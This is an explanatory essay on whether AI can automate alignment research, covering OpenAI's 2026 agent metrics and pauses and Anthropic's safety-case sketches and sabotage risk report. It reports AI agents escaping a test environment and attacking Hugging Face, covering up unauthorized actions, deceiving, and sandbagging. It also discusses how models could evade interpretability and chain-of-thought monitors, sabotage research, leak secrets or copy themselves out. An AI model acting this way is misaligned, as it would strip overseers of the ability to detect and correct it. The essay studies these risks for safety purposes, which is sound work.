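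That is probably true, since the two kinds of research need many of the same skills, but it weakens two of the arguments for the original plan. OpenAI had expected a specialised alignment researcher to be easier to align, but a system that can improve AI in general has much broader abilities. Leike had also counted on the researcher having no customers, but OpenAI's staff now do much of their research with Codex, a coding agent the company also sells.

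Because the same system would do both jobs, it would help alignment only to the extent that OpenAI uses it for alignment research. Even if it speeds up both fields equally, safety research may still be too slow.

### How much research the agents do

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built its research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The technology site Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result itself, and that most of OpenAI's evidence was about spending and volume.

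The best-known figure measures the volume of agent work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of one agent's running time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but the figure counts running time whether or not the work produces a useful result. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they had much more compute to run them on.

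OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded at tasks researchers had given them, and grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents often needed help with longer tasks. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

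The success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable, but it probably excludes much of the conceptual work, where success is hard to judge. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The September figures cover the whole research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and do not separate alignment from other research. This is the most important gap in the data for the timing problem, because the figures suggest that AI is speeding up research at OpenAI but do not show whether alignment research is speeding up as much.

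In November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on how often agents complete tasks without human help. They finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

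Agents succeeded at 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, compared with 46% of tasks half as long. If a longer task were just two of the shorter ones in a row, and the agent had to get both right independently, it would succeed only 21% of the time (0.46 × 0.46). So either agents can recover from early mistakes or researchers give them long tasks that suit them. Doubling the length of the task cut the success rate by about a quarter (35 ÷ 46 = 0.76). If each further doubling did the same, agents would finish about 27% of tasks of one to two working days and 20% of tasks of two to four days. This very rough extrapolation suggests that OpenAI's intern would usually need help with the "few days" of work in its definition, which the definition allows because it requires only that the system work under human direction.

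Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Their average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well they would do at alignment research, where their rate could fall anywhere in that range.

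OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August, and that the heaviest users reached $23,000. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The people OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August can't be compared with figures for how often agents succeeded, because it measures who did most of a task.

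### The 2026 training pause

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns to repeat whatever scores well.

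The pause did not stop all research. Some work resumed under stronger controls, and between 20 July and 6 August most of the RL compute that OpenAI gave to Astra, its newest class of model, was for testing the new safeguards. But on 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

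OpenAI's September report shows that in the week after the new restrictions, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that out of every 100 GPUs in the RL workloads OpenAI analysed, about 25 had been allocated to Astra-class models. Those models then lost about 15 GPUs and the others gained about 13, so the total fell by about 2.

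A slowdown like this delays one model but may not delay the research that leads to the next. OpenAI similarly wrote that compute will naturally flow to other uses when new controls come in, and that discussions about the pace of AI should consider where it goes. If the aim is to let safety catch up, the obvious use for that compute is alignment research. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work into the secure environments first, but its figures do not show how much of the spare compute that work received.

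In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company also announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training before a model could continue. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while researchers did smaller runs to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. These smaller runs are proxy tests for the large one. They are more realistic than tests on a model organism, because researchers don't plant the bad behaviour, but they can still miss a problem that appears only at full scale.

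Automated monitors now watch these runs. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the small chunk of text a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. If an alert was among the most serious, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the run if they could not. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it covered.

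Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic responded to the pause by arguing that its own safeguards prevent behaviour that might require one. Axios noted that neither company was stopping.

### Pachocki's argument for slowing down

On the same day as the September report, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI system tries to do what people ask) from value alignment (whether it acts on good principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar). He considers value alignment more important in the long term. It is also harder to test, because developers need to know how a system will behave in situations its training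 did not cover, including ones where it believes nobody is watching.

Pachocki thinks both of the main ways to train for this have weaknesses. Developers can reward good behaviour during RL, but that behaviour may not carry over to other situations. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people while doing other things that were clearly outside their task. Developers can also try to build on good behaviour a model learned from its original training text, but if they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to reach them.

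Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training. Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to find one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI, so for now he considers being able to check alignment methods arguably even more important than the methods themselves. This is a version of the timing problem, because a good theory might let developers predict how a powerful system will behave before they have to rely on it, but they may need a powerful system to find the theory.

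OpenAI has mainly checked its models through chain-of-thought monitoring, which means inspecting the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI trains the model on its results and tries not to train it on the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do much more without writing it down.

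If so, OpenAI's most important test is becoming less reliable as its agents take on more of the research. Pachocki hopes to repair it, perhaps by training monitors that also have access to a model's internal activity, but he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. He proposes directing automated research at alignment and monitoring, and slowing down when they fall behind. He believes no company has solved either problem well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. In a follow-up on policy, OpenAI promised to push for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

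Kahn found part of the argument circular. Pachocki writes that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to build defences against other AI, which means answering powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument is not circular if other developers will build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does. But every developer can say this about the others, and each one that acts on it gives the rest more reason to do the same.

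Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he does not think that greatly accelerating the field is the right collective choice. OpenAI also admits in its September report that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and that it "cannot assume" that alignment and safety will keep pace. It promises to slow down or stop if it finds a risk unacceptable.

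The approach depends on that promise because the plan sets no date by which alignment must be ready. OpenAI's evidence that it would keep the promise was the summer pause, which is only moderately reassuring. The company did stop valuable training runs, but only after its agents had attacked another company, and it paused RL for only two weeks.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and testing during training

OpenAI soon made another such decision, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

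This is better evidence than the summer pause, because OpenAI acted on a test result without waiting for an incident. It also shows that alignment does not improve automatically from one model to the next. Three weeks earlier, Pachocki had called GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests caught a model whose deception was visible enough to measure, but they might not catch one that deceived more skilfully. Pachocki's warning about monitoring gives some reason to think that catching deception will get harder.

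OpenAI released part of the series. Its *Safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models and has an October safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra.

On the day of the Reuters story, OpenAI also proposed a more formal check. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability, making it difficult to be as rigorous as those industries. Evidence that one model is safe may therefore not carry over to the next, and developers would have to rebuild much of the case for each model, using one that is already partly trained.

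Under the 2023 plan, the team would have validated its automated researcher before handing it the work. OpenAI now tests each model during training, while its agents are already doing research. These tests can catch problems earlier, which matters because a model can do damage before its release, as events in the summer showed. But for questions that only the most capable model can answer, researchers still have only as long as OpenAI is willing to wait.

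Stronger containment could make waiting safer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI trains models in environments without internet access and automatically halts the work if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A fast stop helps only if something notices the problem. OpenAI expects its own models to do most of the security work before long, which raises the question of whether AI systems can be trusted to watch each other.

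OpenAI said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, but it still released GPT-6.2 Astra that month. The researchers it interviewed credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. An AI system can contribute to its successors in this way without being released, so OpenAI's tests before internal use matter more for the timing problem than its tests before release.

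## Anthropic's 2024 sketches of safety cases

Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched what structured safety documents might contain almost two years before OpenAI called for them. His *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (November 2024) sets out three hypothetical arguments that a developer might one day use to show that a very capable model would not sabotage the company running it. The sketches are not Anthropic's policy or a prediction of what it will do, and Grosse writes that none of them fully addresses the risk of sabotage.

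Anthropic wrote the sketches to find out what research such arguments would need. They are useful for studying the timing problem because each one depends on particular tests, some of which can't start until the dangerous model exists.

### AI Safety Levels in 2024

"ASL-4" is one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which the company introduced in September 2023 in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A higher level means more risk and requires stronger safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it by the time its models reached ASL-3, which would have kept the rules one level ahead of the models.

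Anthropic later dropped this promise. Under the revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, the levels referred to sets of technical and operational measures. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 measures to Claude Opus 4 without having publicly defined ASL-4, though it said it had ruled out that the model needed ASL-4 measures. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October revision. The company has since rewritten the policy again.

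When Grosse wrote, there were only likely criteria for ASL-4. A model might meet them if it created a catastrophic risk of misuse (for instance in cyberattacks or biological weapons), could copy itself and survive in the real world, or could do AI research on its own. An automated alignment researcher would need the last of these abilities, so the sketches apply to the kind of model that would take over alignment research.

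### Why inability stops working as an argument

The safety case for a weak model can be short. People try hard to get the model to do something dangerous, and when it fails, they conclude that it isn't capable of it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an argument from total inability. The paper describes three alternatives: the safeguards around the model are strong enough, the model is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers judge them safe.

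The argument from inability no longer holds once a model passes the tests. It can also stop holding earlier, once a model can fail them on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score might then mean either that the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

All three sketches assume some precautions against this. Researchers read the transcripts of failed tasks to check that the model tried. To make holding back harder, they look for the prompts that bring out its best work and, where possible, train it on the test itself. They also test several sizes of the same model. If three smaller versions score 20%, 35% and 50% and the largest scores 30%, the researchers have to explain the drop.

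Such precautions can make the argument work only if the model is actually unable to do harm. Anthropic's Samuel Bowman (2025) said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the company's first real risk report, that current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them.

### The interpretability sketch

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. The main claim of Grosse's interpretability sketch is that the model could not sabotage the organisation or undermine its overseers without setting off a monitor of its internal activity. An alarm would trigger a detailed analysis of what the model had been doing.

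At each token, that activity is a long list of numbers that people can't read directly. Grosse suggests using a sparse autoencoder or something similar. This is a second network that describes the activity as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary:

activity ≈ (strength 1 × feature 1) + (strength 2 × feature 2) + …

Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce the activity as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an intention to deceive.

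The developer next picks out the features that matter for safety. A feature of high concern, such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active. If such features activate more than a handful of times during use inside or outside the company, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. Features of medium concern are a problem only in some contexts. A deception feature, for example, might be active whenever the model plays a dishonest character in a story.

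The rule for high-concern features allows very few false alarms. If people use a model in 10 million sessions and the developer can tolerate five alarms, at most one in 2 million harmless sessions may set off the monitor. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, researchers would need about 6 million harmless test sessions with no alarms. They could collect these on an earlier model, but would have to assume that the features behave the same way in the new one.

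The developer also needs evidence that sabotage depends on the features it is watching. Researchers can switch a feature off in a model organism and see whether the bad behaviour stops. They can also turn features up or down, a technique called steering, to find out whether the model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested.

Two teams then compete to test the whole method. The red team builds a misaligned model organism designed to misbehave in a specific situation without getting caught, such as a sleeper agent, which behaves well until a particular trigger appears. The blue team tries to catch it with the interpretability tools.

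Grosse adds that developers must avoid training the model on the features they rely on. If they penalise a model whenever its deception feature is active, it may learn to deceive without activating the feature.

Several premises remain unproven. Researchers may not find features that reliably separate harmful plans from harmless thoughts about harm. The model organisms may not have become misaligned in the way a real model would. A very capable model might also learn to control its internal activity and so avoid the monitor. Grosse considers this implausible at ASL-4 if the model has had no feedback from the monitor, but he says a real safety case would have to justify this claim, and he has no clear picture of how it would do so.

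Researchers could have started testing that last premise immediately. One reader of the sketches proposed asking Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping the activation of its Golden Gate Bridge feature as low as possible, then checking whether larger models did this better. If they did, the trend might give some warning before a model could hide a dangerous plan this way.

### Can researchers find the right features?

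A sparse autoencoder learns only features that are active on some of its training inputs, but a feature of high concern is, by definition, almost never active in normal use. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* asks how anyone would find such a feature.

Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways to find the features. Researchers could look for them in the model as it was before safety training, or record the model's internal activity while it reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write. They could also instruct the model to behave badly, but a safe model should refuse to do anything catastrophic even when told to. Or they could disturb its internal activity until it misbehaves. All these methods work only if a feature found in artificial conditions is also active when the model misbehaves of its own accord. He thought researchers could get enough evidence to think this likely,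 but would struggle to become highly confident.

Features of medium concern are easier to find. Researchers can identify a deception feature from cases where a model lies harmlessly, such as when it plays the party game Mafia or role-plays a shady car salesman. They can then test whether the feature is also active when a model assures someone that sabotaged code is safe.

Goldowsky-Dill also asked where realistic model organisms would come from. Researchers can already make sleeper agents by poisoning training data, but a realistic schemer is much harder to make. Developers could wait for the first model that really schemes against them, then catch and study it, which he called a risky game.

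The reply on the sketch's behalf conceded most of this. It acknowledged that finding features of high concern was an open problem, and that there might be no single feature that is a good enough sign of bad intent. A combination might work better. For example, the monitor could sound an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and the features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not. The reply took no position on where the model organisms would come from.

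Another reader objected that if a model organism stops misbehaving when a feature is switched off, this shows only that that particular organism needed the feature. A different model might commit sabotage through another combination of features, or through a mechanism that features don't describe well. More intelligent models would probably have more ways to do it, so the evidence would get weaker as it became more important.

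A more sympathetic reader thought the method could still reduce the risk a lot. If researchers found one feature that was necessary for misbehaviour in all of a diverse, realistic set of model organisms, he would be more than about 80% confident that it would catch any particular attempt by an ASL-4 schemer. That would cut the risk at least fivefold, provided the developer got convincing evidence of wrongdoing and then shut the model down. He added that researchers must find the feature without much searching through the bad cases, presumably because a search through millions of features will turn up some that fit by chance. He also doubted that they would find such a feature.

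Even perfect results on model organisms would leave considerable uncertainty. If the tools caught 20 out of 20, and real saboteurs were a random sample from the same population, a developer could be 95% confident only that the tools would miss fewer than 14% of real saboteurs. But real saboteurs would not be such a sample. Later experiments by Szablewski and colleagues showed how much the result can depend on how researchers train in a flaw, even when the flaw is the same.

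So the evidence the sketch could plausibly produce would justify using the monitor as one of several safeguards, but not claiming that sabotage cannot get past it.

### The incentives sketch

In another sketch, Grosse considers whether ordinary training would reward a model for deceiving its developers. If it wouldn't, he reasons, deception is unlikely to become the model's main strategy once people are using it.

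During RLHF, researchers give the model a secret scratchpad where it reasons before it answers. The reward model receives only the answer, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to make its reasoning look innocent. Researchers read the scratchpads and sort the samples into deceptive and non-deceptive groups. They compare the average rewards of the two groups, track whether deception becomes more common during training, and check whether any cluster of deceptive samples scores higher than the non-deceptive clusters.

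An example shows why the average is not enough. Suppose each extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as common by the end of training, as it does in a standard simplified model of RLHF. Suppose also that all honest answers get the same score, and that one answer in 10,000 starts out deceptive. Nine-tenths of the deceptive answers score one point less than honest ones, and the remaining tenth score five points more. Deceptive answers then score 0.4 points less on average than honest ones. Yet the high-scoring tenth become 148 times as common, which raises the overall rate of deceptive answers 15-fold, to about one in 660.

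Researchers could use model organisms to test this method too, by deliberately rewarding deception and seeing whether their measurements detect it. This would work only in a model that writes down its deceptive reasoning.

The argument needs three further premises, which Grosse does not treat as established. First, the scratchpad has to reveal the reasoning that matters, but a model may have internal processes that it never writes down. Second, what researchers find in training has to carry over to real use, where a model might have opportunities that it never had in training. Third, the pretrained model must not already be deceptive before RLHF begins. If it were, showing that RLHF does not reward deception would not be enough. Burns and colleagues had relied on a similar assumption in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments.

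The scratchpad premise has since become harder to defend. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported the same weakening of written reasoning that Pachocki had described at OpenAI. Researchers could still run every measurement in the incentives sketch on a model with this weakness, but a clean result would be weaker evidence than it would have been in 2024.

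### When the tests could start and who would run them

Grosse's remaining sketch allows that the model may be misaligned, and relies on restricting and monitoring its use so that it cannot do catastrophic harm. The restrictions would also make the model less useful.

Researchers could have begun work on all three sketches in 2024, using proxies. None of the arguments could be completed that way:

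| Sketch | Possible in 2024 | Has to wait for the new model | Who runs the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | Catching model organisms, and measuring false alarms on existing models | Finding the new model's own features and checking that they work as expected | Red and blue teams of researchers, using automated tools |
| Incentives | Trying out the measurements on existing models during training | Comparing rewards while the new model trains | The researchers who oversee its training |
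| Restriction and monitoring | Trying out safeguards on weaker models | Checking that the safeguards hold against the finished model | Researchers, with help from weaker AI systems that they trust |

The incentives tests would give the earliest warning, because researchers can run them before training is finished. A developer that saw training reward deception could stop and change the reward. Most of the decisive interpretability tests need a model that has, or nearly has, the dangerous abilities. Researchers could start these tests on partly trained versions, but they would have to repeat them as the model changed.

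People carry out most of this work, so the arguments don't depend on first aligning an AI to do it. But people work slowly, and if a company used the new model for research while they were still testing it, the model could help build its successor before they finished the safety case. The sketches contain no estimate of how long the tests would take.

One reader welcomed the detail but expected companies to write real safety cases hurriedly, only once they were already training the model, and not to publish them. Another doubted that even published cases would change much, since a company might write them grudgingly and not take them seriously. The first replied that publishing a case a year early would at least give outside scientists time to criticise it, and that their pressure might force the company to improve it.

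In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had published sketches of arguments it might use in a safety case, but had never prepared a complete safety case covering the risks from a model's misaligned goals. Its published risk reports have since applied parts of these arguments to real models.

### What *The Checklist* expects before AI takes over the research

Bowman published *The Checklist* on 3 September 2024, two months before the sketches. The essay describes what Anthropic or a similar company would have to do for superhuman AI to go well. Bowman leads a safety research group at Anthropic, but he made no commitments on the company's behalf and expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few of his major points.

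Bowman divides the work into three periods according to what the strongest models can do. He defines the periods relative to transformative AI, meaning AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research.

| Period | Strongest models | Main alignment task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | Not yet transformative | Align the first transformative systems well enough to get useful research out of them |
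| "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework" | Just becoming transformative, and still mostly understandable | Work out how to align substantially superhuman AI, largely with automated researchers |
| Life after transformative AI | Broadly superhuman | None, because the main problems should already be solved |

Bowman puts most of the work in the first period, before AI takes over much of the research. By the end of it, developers should have largely solved the problem of training early transformative systems to behave well, and should have safeguards that would prevent serious harm if that training failed. He wants the company to keep a few detailed draft safety cases and choose its safety research partly to fill gaps in them. Evaluations should be ready one level ahead, so that a company reaching ASL-4 already has strong tests for ASL-5. The company should also be prepared to pause, which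 means planning for the damage to its finances and staff morale.

Bowman accepts some risk that the first automated researchers will be misaligned, because developers would not yet trust them with the most important decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour before it caused a catastrophe. In 2025 Anthropic researchers developed this into a strategy of repeatedly looking for and correcting misalignment in the first systems that run important alignment projects on their own. They thought models that could automate much of AI research were plausibly only a couple of years away.

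Bowman sets a higher standard than OpenAI had in one respect. Leike was willing to accept an inefficient system that only OpenAI used, but Bowman thought a company should look for alignment methods that don't depend on experts watching everything. He thought that relying on an in-house research assistant under heavy expert monitoring might work, but that it would put the company in a very delicate situation because it would need to release transformative systems fairly soon to stay in business.

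The second period has a much stricter requirement: before it ends, developers must have "fully, perfectly" solved the core problems of alignment, or a related problem such as corrigibility (getting an AI system to accept correction and shutdown). Bowman thinks that by then they will have the advantage of studying models much closer to the ones they eventually need to align, and of human-level AI researchers that can do much of the work.

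This order, with automation first, real tests second and severe harm third, works only if there is enough time between the tests and the harm. Bowman writes that AI-accelerated research could lead to substantially superhuman systems within months or years of transformative AI, and that the second period may end abruptly. He also assumes that danger increases fairly predictably with ability, so that the first systems able to do the research can't already overpower their developers. He considers this assumption plausible but not certain.

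Testing also gets harder in the second period because AI accelerates research. In the first period, a company can leave a safety margin between evaluations, so researchers can continue for a while after a model passes one. In the second, any significant advance in training or prompting could make an existing model more dangerous. Bowman therefore expects evaluations to become nearly constant and largely automatic, at a time when models may recognise the tests and reason strategically without writing their reasoning down.

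Bowman also has people do some of the checking. Anthropic's safety teams do the first round, and its Alignment Stress-Testing team separately looks for weaknesses in any important safety claim. The board, advised by outside partners, makes the final decision. Bowman thought the most urgent problem Anthropic could not solve itself was the lack of respected outside organisations to judge such claims.

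One critic of the essay focused on the word "perfectly". Bowman had named no concrete research projects likely to produce a perfect solution, and the critic thought few plausible ones existed. He would aim for AI systems about as capable as the best human experts and trustworthy enough for people to rely on their judgement, even on questions where nobody can check the answer. He also wanted more than three years between having such systems and any need to build substantially superhuman AI, with huge amounts of AI labour going into ways to slow the race, such as better methods for verifying international agreements.

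Like Leike's human-level researcher, this is an easier target than aligned superhuman AI, but people would still have to judge whether the systems are trustworthy. The extra years would come after that judgement, too late to prevent a mistake in it.

### Interpretability in December 2026

Bowman hoped that interpretability would provide some of the most reliable evidence in a safety case. Anthropic's interpretability team was then trying to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts interact.

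On 3 December 2026 the team announced that over the past year it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, after publishing negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks (Nanda et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

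Part of Lindsey's reason is urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, developers have a greater need for monitors that examine the model's internals. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

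These incidents are a partial answer to Goldowsky-Dill's question about where realistic test cases would come from. Researchers can now test their tools on examples of serious misbehaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the models. But some of these examples became available only after models had acted against real targets, the danger he had warned about. The incidents also don't prove long-term scheming, so they may be poor stand-ins for the saboteur in Grosse's sketch.

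Some of the sketch's tools have proved useful. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware that it was in a test, without needing a full explanation of how the model works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and colleagues, uses this example to argue for practical work of this kind.

Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own internal activity, or "thoughts", into readable text, and has found a kind of internal workspace that holds thoughts missing from the model's output. According to Lindsey, tools that produce such translations are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses on its models in production.

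This partly solves the problem of finding features of high concern, since nobody has to list every dangerous feature in advance. But the newer tools rely on another AI system, a version of Claude, for some of the interpreting, and someone has to check its work. A translation could be wrong or omit the relevant thought. In the 2024 sketch, people chose the features and a simple rule raised the alarm.

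The team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Grosse's interpretability sketch relies on them as one, because its main claim is that no sabotage gets past the monitor. So as of December 2026 the sketch's central premise is still unproven, although Claude already leads a substantial share of Anthropic's research and development. The 18-month limit on the team's medium-term work runs to June 2028, three months after OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher.

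Some researchers still hope for a fuller explanation. The field turned to sparse autoencoders partly because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. He found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image model that had helped persuade researchers. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

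If Cammarata is right, researchers could monitor a model's own neurons without first training an autoencoder to untangle them. This kind of interpretability would also be relatively easy to automate, because AI agents could run the experiments on a large scale. Researchers would still have to show that a model could not commit sabotage without activating the neurons they monitor.

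## Anthropic's published risk reports, 2025–2026

Anthropic published its first risk report on a real model, the *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on 28 October 2025, almost a year after Grosse's sketches. Anthropic (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of acting on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe.

The report on Opus 4 was a practice run. Anthropic had promised to write an argument of this kind for any model that crossed its ASL-4 threshold for AI research, and it had determined that Opus 4 did not. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the post announcing the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained that they preferred "risk report" to "safety case" because they were describing how much risk there was, not arguing that the company had reduced it to a set level.

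### How a model might sabotage its developer

Anthropic limited the report to harm that a model causes largely by its own actions. It left out deliberate misuse by people, and everyday faults such as flattering users. It then described nine pathways by which sabotage could prepare the way for a catastrophe. Seven of them take place inside Anthropic, where Claude is likely to get powerful access earliest, and the others in rival AI companies and in governments. Five of the nine show how the reasoning went:

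| Pathway | What the model would have to do | Anthropic's main reasons for thinking it unlikely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Many simple acts | No sign of a lasting motive (strong), people involved in all critical work (moderate) |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | A few complex acts | No sign of a lasting motive, and monitoring (both moderate) |
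| Poisoning the training data of later models | A moderate number of moderately complex acts | No sign of a lasting motive (strong), filters and spot checks (moderate) |
| Leaking company secrets | A few simple acts | No sign of a lasting motive (moderate), monitoring (weak) |
| Copying itself to an outside server | A few complex acts | High odds of detection (strong) |

The pathways involving safety research would directly corrupt automated alignment research. Anthropic thought that a model deliberately working badly would be unlikely to more than triple the time an experiment took, because people took part in every critical stage. But a threefold delay would cancel a threefold speed-up from using AI, and Anthropic expected this protection to weaken as it automated more of the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage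 Risk Report* (2025) that a model could also do damage by steering researchers in the wrong direction, even if all its code worked.

Leaks were the kind of sabotage Anthropic was least able to rule out. In a small test of 11 scenarios, each run 10 times, Opus 4 came across documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer, and it leaked nothing. Even if those 110 runs were independent and realistic, they would be consistent with a leak rate of up to about 2.7% (at 95% confidence). Anthropic considered this tolerable because a leak is much further from causing a catastrophe than the other kinds of sabotage.

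### Three claims about Claude Opus 4

Most of the argument depends on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, it could not reliably hide what it was doing during them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It sometimes got two-digit arithmetic wrong, and it tried to collect payments using account numbers it had made up. Anthropic doubted that the model was faking these errors, because a saboteur that looked incompetent would lose the access it needed. METR disagreed, since a misaligned model might prefer to look weak while it waited for a better opportunity.

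To test whether Opus 4 could hide its actions, Anthropic gave it an ordinary task along with a secret harmful one to finish without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning, it could not avoid mentioning the harmful task. Anthropic also instructed it to do machine-learning research badly without getting caught. Its sabotage was generally either obvious often enough that a monitor would catch it or so slight that the work was still adequate. Anthropic warned that better prompting might noticeably improve Opus 4's performance.

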